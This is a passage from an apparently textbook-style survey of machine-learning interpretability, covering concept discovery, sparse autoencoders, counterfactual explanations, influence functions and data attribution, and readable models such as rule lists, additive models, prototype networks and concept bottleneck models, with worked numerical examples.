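"Network Dissection" also replaced the 256 units of one layer with random combinations of them, using a rotation that the next layer can undo, so the network's output need not change. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units therefore match human concepts far more often than random combinations do, although a network can work just as well without this match. The method can't recognise a concept that is missing from its labelled collection, which is a serious gap when searching for unforeseen confounders.

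### Discovering concepts and locating them

Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) to find concepts without labels:

1. Take about 50 pictures of a class and cut each one into segments at three levels of detail, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Group segments with similar activations and discard the outliers.
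4. Treat each group as a concept and compute its TCAV score.

The groups of segments make sense to people. Thirty participants found the odd one out among six segments in 99% of questions, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training pictures that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

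"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" uses TCAV to rank concepts in its last step, so it checks the ranking by removing concepts from the pictures. Removing the top five caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The method still has a weakness: it removes outliers, so a tag that appears in only a few pictures may never form a group.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), from Achtibat and colleagues, links concepts to heatmaps. It runs relevance propagation as usual, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of the neurons that represent one concept:

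R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · δ_j · R_j

Here z_ij is what input i contributed to neuron j, z_j is the neuron's total, and δ_j is 1 for the selected neurons and 0 for the rest. This gives a separate heatmap for each concept, and the heatmaps for a whole layer add up to the ordinary one. To show what a neuron detects, the method displays the pictures in which the neuron received the most relevance, cropped to the relevant part. Choosing pictures by highest activation is less reliable, since a neuron can be active without affecting the prediction.

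For a picture that VGG-16 classified as "safe", the heatmap highlighted a band with a watermark. CRP traced this to several channels, which are sets of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions. These channels responded to white strokes in writing. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 most relevant channels and found that the watermark had helped the network but had not been decisive. They then looked for other pictures where one of these channels was relevant, and found similar watermarks in the classes "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener". The same channel also helped recognise pumas by their whiskers, so deleting it could harm valid predictions.

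They also asked people to judge from explanations whether a black border around a picture had affected a network's prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated Gradients | 54% | 50% |

People who saw Integrated Gradients did worst but reported the highest confidence. All participants knew which fault to look for, so the study doesn't show how well CRP helps people discover an unknown one.

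### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction in the activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions without labels. It is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations x through a much longer list z, often with 32 times as many numbers:

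z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Researchers usually have a language model name a feature by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't. Concept bottleneck models, by contrast, need a list of concepts before training.

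An autoencoder's sparsity penalty can merge concepts that occur together. If "horse" has the direction (1, 0) and "tag" has (0, 1), a tagged horse has activations of (1, 1). Two separate features reconstruct these activations with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single "tagged horse" feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs them with a penalty of only 1.41. If most tags appear with horses, the autoencoder may therefore never form a separate feature for the tag.

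Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared these features with linear probes, which are classifiers trained directly on a network's activations, like the one that defines a concept vector. On 113 text-classification datasets, classifiers built on the features beat the ordinary methods in only 2.2% of cases. They gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled either. One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but dropped to 0.64 on French translations. (AUC is the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

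The features did reveal dataset faults. One responded mainly to punctuation, which led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the AI-written texts in a dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. Another pointed to wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. The researchers later found that an ordinary probe could reveal both faults.

A more basic doubt is whether the features are the network's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. These scored nearly as well as normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer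 than others. Four leading autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that good functional scores don't guarantee reproducible features.

Results like those of Kantamneni and colleagues led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results concern tasks where the concept is known beforehand, and that the method's strength is finding concepts nobody thought to specify. They cite work on hypothesis generation and on tracing how language models compute their answers. The distinction is fair because training a probe requires labelled examples of the concept. But the random baselines also scored well on interpretability, so a clearly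 named feature is only a hypothesis about what the model uses, one that researchers still have to test by changing the input or the activations.

### Searching all of a model's neurons

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets users search a vision model's neurons by typing a word. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most, usually 30, and crops them to the relevant part. A model such as CLIP then places these pictures in a space shared with text, where similar meanings lie close together. The average position of the pictures represents the neuron. A search for "watermark" returns the neurons closest to that word, and CRP shows which classes they affect. SemanticLens also shows neurons that matter for a class but match none of the user's concepts, which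 partly answers the objection that people may not think of the right concepts.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the neurons relevant to "ox" included some for palm trees, carts, Indian people and watermarks. Dreyer and colleagues tested the first three with generated pictures that had no ox. The "ox" score separated pictures showing only one of the three from real ox pictures almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. When pictures showed all three together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them. The network relies on these features, but each has only a small effect on its own.

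The labels can also miss part of what a model uses. Dreyer and colleagues switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a skin-cancer classifier because those neurons responded to confounders such as plasters, rulers and reddened skin. Adding a red tint to pictures without melanoma still reduced accuracy by more than 20%, and only retraining made the model much less sensitive to these confounders.

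## Explaining with changed inputs and with training examples

Heatmaps and concepts describe what a model responds to, but people often want to know what would have changed an output, or which training examples led to it. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that gets a different decision, so it can reveal a feature the decision depended on. Training-data attribution scores training examples by their effect on an output, so it can help trace the model's reliance on that feature back to the dataset.

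### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest realistic change to an input that alters the model's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions under European data-protection law. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model to understand this explanation. The explanation is also easy to check by changing the inputs and observing the output, as *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out.

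To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, Wachter and his co-authors keep the model's weights fixed and minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the prediction loss, which is small when the score f(x′) is near the desired score y′. The second is the distance from the original input. The search repeats with a larger λ until the score is close enough to y′. For the distance, they suggest

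d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of people in the dataset from the median value. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale, and using absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged.

Suppose a bank calculates

score = income − 1.5 × debt + years in current job

with money in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores 34 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has been in the same job for four years scores 19, which is 15 too few. If the median absolute deviations are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 3 for years, these changes would all be just enough:

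| Change | New values | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | £45,000 | 1.5 |
| Income and debt | £36,000 income, £4,000 debt | 2.1 |
| Debt only | No debt | 2.5 |
| Years only | 19 years in the job | 5 |

The nearest counterfactual is an income of £45,000. With λ = 0.01, the search stops at £40,000 because the penalty for missing the target is so small. It reaches £44,500 with λ = 0.1 and £44,950 with λ = 1.

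The nearest counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. If debts varied twice as much among the bank's customers, clearing the debt would have a distance of 1.25 and become the nearest counterfactual, even though the model and the applicant are the same. With unscaled squared differences, the nearest counterfactual would change all three features, to an income of £33,500, a debt of £4,700 and 7.5 years in the job. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that the numerical scales of different features rarely map onto one another, so no single distance is the correct one. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which one can find by starting the search from several random inputs.

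A change that reverses the model's decision on paper may fail when the applicant acts on it. The calculation raises the income and keeps the other inputs fixed, but the applicant may have to change jobs to earn £45,000. Their years in the job would then drop to zero, the score would be 30, and the bank would refuse again. They would need £49,000 instead. The method doesn't account for how one feature affects another, so someone has to supply that knowledge before a counterfactual can serve as advice. This matters less when looking for faults in a model, because that only requires knowing how the score depends on the inputs.

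### Counterfactuals and bias

Wachter and her co-authors also trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. They used data known to produce models biased against black students. When they searched for inputs that would give an average predicted grade, the search returned impossible values, such as a race of 0.3 when only 0 and 1 are valid. They then ran the search once with race fixed at each valid value and kept the result closer to the student's original data. The counterfactuals for black students now changed their race to white, which shows that the network used race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged wouldn't show that the network ignored it, because each counterfactual gives only one set of changes that is enough to alter the predicted grade.

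If a score above 0.5 counts as "horse", counterfactuals reveal that the horse-and-tag model uses the tag. In a tagged picture without a horse, removing the tag changes the decision. In a tagged horse picture, the counterfactual has to remove both the horse and the tag, so it reveals the tag's influence, which occlusion missed. A gradient search that starts from the tagged horse picture would never find this counterfactual, because both slopes are 0 there. Starting from random points usually avoids this problem.

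### Keeping changed images realistic

For photographs, finding the smallest pixel change that alters a network's decision gives poor explanations. That change usually consists of tiny adjustments to many pixels, which people can barely see. It is called an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues describe it as "a counterfactual by a different name". The altered picture falls slightly outside the range of real images, so people can learn little from it about how the network treats real ones.

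A generative model can keep the search among realistic pictures. If G turns a short list of numbers z into a picture, one can search over z instead of the pixels:

minimise λ · (f(G(z)) − y′)² + d(x, G(z))

Every candidate is then a picture that the generator can produce, which rules out most adversarial noise. Another approach uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ACE that filters the gradients through the denoising process and then undoes unnecessary pixel changes.

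Bender and colleagues give an example from a collection of celebrity portraits with few blond men. They took pictures of blond women and generated counterfactuals that the classifier would label "not blond". Some of these showed blond men, so the classifier was treating a person's sex as evidence of hair colour. They then used such pictures, with corrected labels, to retrain the classifier. They also point out that attribution methods can miss a reliance on colour, size or position, and can't highlight the absence of a feature. A counterfactual can show all of these because it is a complete picture.

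As with generated fillings, the generator can reproduce the dataset's correlations. If it removes the tag whenever it removes the horse, a classifier that uses only the horse will appear to rely on the tag too. Pasting the tag back into the generated picture and running the classifier again would reveal the mistake.

### Influence functions

Training-data attribution asks how an output would change if a training example were missing. For an input x and a training example z_i, the effect is

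f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₋ᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights after training on the whole dataset and θ₋ᵢ for the weights after training without z_i. Measuring this directly for every picture in ImageNet would take 1.2 million training runs.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect without retraining. They calculate how the weights would shift if one example counted slightly less, and extrapolate to removing it. With n training examples, removing z_i changes the loss L (the error that training minimises) on a test input by about

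(1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_i)

- ∇L(z_i) is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the weights. It measures how strongly the example pulls on each weight.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It is large in directions where the other examples hold the weights in place only weakly.
- ∇L(z_test) measures how the loss on the test input responds to a change in the weights.

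Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and predicts θ for every input. If the training labels are 1, 1, 1 and 5 and the loss is ½(θ − y)², training gives the average, θ = 2. For the example labelled 5, the gradient is 2 − 5 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so removing it should change θ by an estimated ¼ · (−3) = −0.75. Retraining without it gives θ = 1, a change of −1. With 100 examples, the estimate would be only 1% too small.

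For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by iteratively approximating the product of its inverse and the test gradient. Computing each training example's influence then requires only that example's gradient and its dot product with that result.

The theory assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its single lowest point. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) questions the method for deep networks, which do not meet these conditions. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a convolutional network that had not finished training, the correlation between estimates and retraining results was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. But this network had only 2,616 weights, and Koh and Liang continued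 training from the existing weights instead of starting again.

### Finding mislabelled and harmful examples

Influence functions can help people decide which labels to check. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. They ranked the emails by how much training on each one affected the model's loss on that same email. Checking emails in this order found the wrong labels sooner than checking those with the highest loss first or picking emails at random.

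They also created a bias in the hospital records of 20,000 diabetic patients. The records included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. A model trained on these records misclassified many other children. Its weights didn't make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the "child" feature. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples. A related calculation, which measures the effect of changing a training example's features, pointed to the "child" feature.

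Influential training examples need not resemble the input. When Koh and Liang examined a network that sorted pictures of dogs and fish, some of the training pictures that most helped it recognise a fish were of dogs. They also used influence to design harmful training examples, retraining only the network's last layer. For 57% of the test pictures that the network had classified correctly, an invisible change to one of its 1,800 training pictures made the retrained network wrong.

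The four children stood out because there were so few, but a common spurious correlation is harder to trace. Suppose a linear model, score = a·h + b·t, learns from 100 tagged pictures of horses, 96 pictures with neither a horse nor a tag, and 4 tagged pictures without a horse. Training minimises the sum of squared errors plus a² + b², a penalty that keeps the weights small. The score of a tagged picture without a horse is b, which should be 0.

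| Training set | b |
|---|---|
| All 200 pictures | 0.165 |
| One tagged horse removed | 0.165 |
| All 100 tagged horses removed | 0 |
| One tagged picture without a horse removed | 0.198 |
| All 4 tagged pictures without a horse removed | 0.498 |

The model learned to use the tag from the tagged horses, but removing one of them changes b by only 0.00001. Removing one of the four exceptions changes it about 2,400 times as much. A developer who deleted the most influential examples without checking the direction of their effect would make the bias worse. Summing the influence-function estimates for all 100 tagged horses doesn't fix this, because it puts b at 0.164 after their removal, when the true value is 0. Koh and Liang left the effect of whole groups as an open question.

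### TRAK and exact influence

Later methods reduce the cost. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), TracIn avoids the inverse Hessian, while LoGra and others work with fewer parameters. To compare such methods, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, train new models on random halves of the dataset. For each half, they add up the attribution scores of its examples and check how well these sums rank the new models' outputs. Older influence estimates do poorly on this test. Datamodels, which fit the scores directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained models, do well but are very expensive. TRAK is about as accurate with less than a hundredth of the computation:

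1. Treat the network as linear in its weights near their trained values, so that each example's gradient serves as its list of features.
2. Shorten every gradient g_i by multiplying it by a random matrix, φ_i = Pᵀg_i. This roughly preserves how similar the gradients are to one another.
3. Score each training example for an input z by φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i · (1 − p_i). Φ is the table of all the shortened gradients, and p_i is the probability the model gives to the example's correct label.
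4. Average the results over several models trained on random subsets.
5. Shrink all the scores slightly and set the smallest to zero.

Step 3 has the same form as an influence function, with a much smaller table in place of the Hessian.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the influence exactly. They give every training example an adjustable weight and calculate the slope of the output with respect to these weights through every step of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that this takes about as much computation as the training run. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data and retrained an image classifier, their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the retrained models' losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned (trained further) on instructions, the correlation was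 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

These figures apply to a single model, retrained with the same random starting weights and the same order of examples. The method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures must be adapted first. Even an exact slope gives only a linear estimate, so it would also give 0.164 for the 100 tagged horses.

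### Attribution in language models

Repeated information makes attribution less accurate in language models too. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents appeared in its top 50. On the same measures, EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, fell from 70% to 45%.

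Yu and colleagues found two causes. First, the usual training loss multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so a well-learned fact produces almost no gradient. Second, averaging over a whole document dilutes the contribution of the few tokens that state the fact. They removed the factor 1 − p and, for methods that score each token, counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test of a simple gradient method, the share of correct documents found rose from 1% to 100%.

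They also tested the changes on an existing benchmark by removing the top-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring the loss of factual accuracy. The changes increased that loss from 8% to 40% for TRAK and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, so the new rankings were better at finding documents the model had depended on.

Results for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, are less encouraging. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They then retrained the models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept only the test cases that the retrained model got wrong. For the largest model and the best of three influence methods, 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the target pattern for phrases such as "there are few". The figure was 30%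 for reflexives such as "himself", where a simple keyword search scored 100%, and at most 35% for facts.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that people who act on such rankings may blame or delete the wrong data.

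## Models built to be readable

People can read an interpretable model's computation directly, which avoids the risk of an unfaithful post-hoc explanation. How much accuracy such a model loses depends mainly on the kind of data.

### Rule lists and scoring systems

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a model tries in order until one applies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows one that predicts whether police will arrest a released prisoner within two years:

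1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences meets the second rule, so the model predicts an arrest. A reader can also see from the rules that the model would predict no arrest for a 24-year-old with the same record.

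The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida, by minimising

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to stay in the list. If three rules misclassify 34% of people and a fourth would reduce this to 33.5%, the totals are 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 for three rules and 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375 for four, so the algorithm keeps three. Testing every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them in advance. It found the best list for these data in under a minute. Older algorithms, which add one condition at a time, may use 200 conditions when five would be enough.

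A scoring system adds up points. One of Rudin's examples gives a point for being aged 18 to 24 and another for having at least two prior arrests, and it also scores a few other items. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f_K(x_K)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability p of "yes". Each f is a curve that converts one feature's value into a number, and b is a constant. The function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where contributions can be added. For probabilities, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the total converts back to a probability as p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)).

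Here is an invented model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, with b = −2. The age curve is −1 below age 50, 0 from 50 to 74, and +1 from age 75 up. The asthma curve is −0.9 for patients with asthma and +0.1 for those without it.

| Patient | Constant | Age | Asthma | Total | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, no asthma | −2 | +1 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 80, asthma | −2 | +1 | −0.9 | −1.9 | 13% |
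| 40, no asthma | −2 | −1 | +0.1 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 40, asthma | −2 | −1 | −0.9 | −3.9 | 2% |

These sums are the exact model, not an approximation of it. Asthma lowers the total by 1 at every age, which divides the odds of dying by about 2.7. If one patient in ten has asthma, the asthma curve averages zero. Developers normally shift every curve to average zero so that they can delete one without changing the average total.

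Separate curves can't represent features that substitute for each other, such as the horse (h) and the tag (t) in the horse-and-tag model. Adding a term for the pair solves this, because min(1, h + t) = h + t − ht whenever h and t are 0 or 1. A reader can then delete the two terms that contain t, which leaves h, the correct answer.

### The asthma case

The pneumonia example simplifies a real case that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model in which every curve is a straight line.

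A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, found that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that asthmatics probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home, without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

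The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers rejected the networks and chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma from negative to zero or positive.

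Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with terms for pairs of features on 14,199 patients from the project. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. They describe repairing the model by removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In the invented example, removing the term raises the predicted risk for an 80-year-old with asthma from 13% to 27%, and redrawing it as +0.9 raises it to 48%. Doctors have to choose the size of the correction, because the data contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care.

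The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The 1990s team had missed both patterns, so its worry about undiscovered ones was justified. Another graph showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as 0.

Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem. Related features, such as wheezing, could take over its effect and make the pattern harder to see. The pattern is also useful for some purposes. An insurer estimating how many patients will survive should count asthma as lowering the risk, because the patients will receive the treatment.

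### Neural additive models

Caruana and colleagues built their curves from small decision trees. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network for each feature and added up the outputs. They also introduced a neuron that computes f(e^w · (x − b)), because ordinary networks tend to learn curves that are too smooth for data with sudden jumps. A small change in the neuron's weight w can make the curve much steeper. On intensive-care mortality data, however, smooth and jumpy curves gave about the same AUC, 0.829, so a jump in a curve is weak evidence of a real threshold.

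They compared readable and unrestricted models on four datasets. Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for error.

| Model | Intensive-care deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | House prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
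| Additive model built from trees | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost (many combined trees) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The additive models perform almost as well as the unrestricted ones on the first two tasks. On house prices, the neural additive model's error is 14% higher than the unrestricted network's, possibly because a location depends on latitude and longitude together.

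Additive models can also grow too large to read. Caruana and colleagues trained one on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days. It matched the best unrestricted method they tried, with an AUC of 0.783, but it had 4,456 terms. They suggest showing a doctor the terms that matter most for one patient, such as the one for 19 hospital stays in the past year. The contribution shown for each term is exact, but a short list leaves out most of the terms in the model.

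### Rudin's argument and the accuracy trade-off

Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, instead of explaining black boxes. She counts a model as a black box if it is secret or too complicated to understand. An explanation that always matched such a model could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether it agrees in a particular case. Even an explanation that always gives the same predictions may use different features. For example, an explanation that uses race could imitate a model that uses only age and criminal record, because these are correlated with race.

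Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it. The three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, but a company would have difficulty charging for it.

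Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would make organisations report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) later restates the proposed ban so that deployers would have to show that no interpretable model has similar accuracy, a requirement that would rule out nearly all black boxes in such decisions.

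Many researchers doubt that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes. Das and Rad write that decision trees and rule-based models suffer from a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni chart the same trade-off, but note that simple models compete well on simpler problems. Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful features. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked for a black box with an explanation, but an additive model that she co-developed performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved accuracy more than changing the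 algorithm did.

She also argues that accurate interpretable models are plausible in theory. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The argument doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given dataset or provide a way to find it.

The COMPAS comparison doesn't show that a rule list can match a neural network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. However, Rudin cites other studies where standard machine-learning methods did no better at predicting arrests. On tabular data, the results support her claim that the trade-off is often small, though the house-price results show that it doesn't always disappear.

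### Prototype networks

Readable models are harder to build for images, because a rule about a single pixel means little. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that linear models and shallow trees can't capture the features that competitive image classification requires. Readable image models therefore use a neural network for the early steps and make only the final steps readable.

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures:

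1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers.
2. For each prototype, the model measures how similar the picture's patches are to it.
3. It multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

The model matched the head, throat and feathers of a photographed clay-coloured sparrow to prototypes from other pictures of that species. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, describes how training ties prototypes to real pictures. Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes, then replaces each prototype with a patch from a training image, and finally fits the weights.

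Chen, Li and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the same kind of network without prototypes. Listing its prototypes could also help a developer find dataset bias, for example by showing that one of the prototypes for "horse" is a copyright tag.

The convolutional network still determines what counts as similar, though, and that step is not readable. Two matching patches don't show whether the model compared colour or shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain the prototypes, so even this design can need post-hoc explanation.

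### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then uses those predictions to predict the output. Researchers use concept vectors, by contrast, to look for concepts in a network after training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where g turns the input into concept values and f turns these into the output. Developers can train g and f separately, in sequence or together.

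They tested the design on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. When they trained both parts together, the bottleneck model had a slightly smaller error than a standard network on the X-rays (0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3). It misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. People had to label the concepts in the training data, but on the X-rays one bottleneck model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training set.

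A user can also correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the concept's value and the prediction updates. Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from labels in the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well doctors would correct the concepts.

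Koh and colleagues also tested whether the bottleneck protects against a spurious correlation. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background and changed the pairings at test time. The standard network had an error rate of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the best bottleneck models. Several species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against several backgrounds and is less strongly linked to any one. The error is still large, and Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts.

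### Information that leaks past the concepts

Leakage occurs when a concept value carries more information than its name suggests. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates this with a model that predicts whether handwritten digits are odd or even. The model's only concepts were "4" and "5", and the dataset contained no 4s or 5s, so the concepts should have been useless. The model could still use their values to predict the answer.

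*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces such leakage to the use of probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. Suppose a 9 gets a probability of 0.03 of being a 4, because it looks a little like one, and a 0 gets 0.001. Both mean "not a 4", but the second part of the model can learn that 0.03 goes with odd numbers. In symbols, a concept leaks information about the task if

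I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept label, Ĉ is the model's version of it and Y is the correct output. I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another.

Accurate concept predictions don't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted values. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values contain extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round the values to 0 or 1 and so remove the small differences between them. But "Promises and Pitfalls" found that even random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about simple images.

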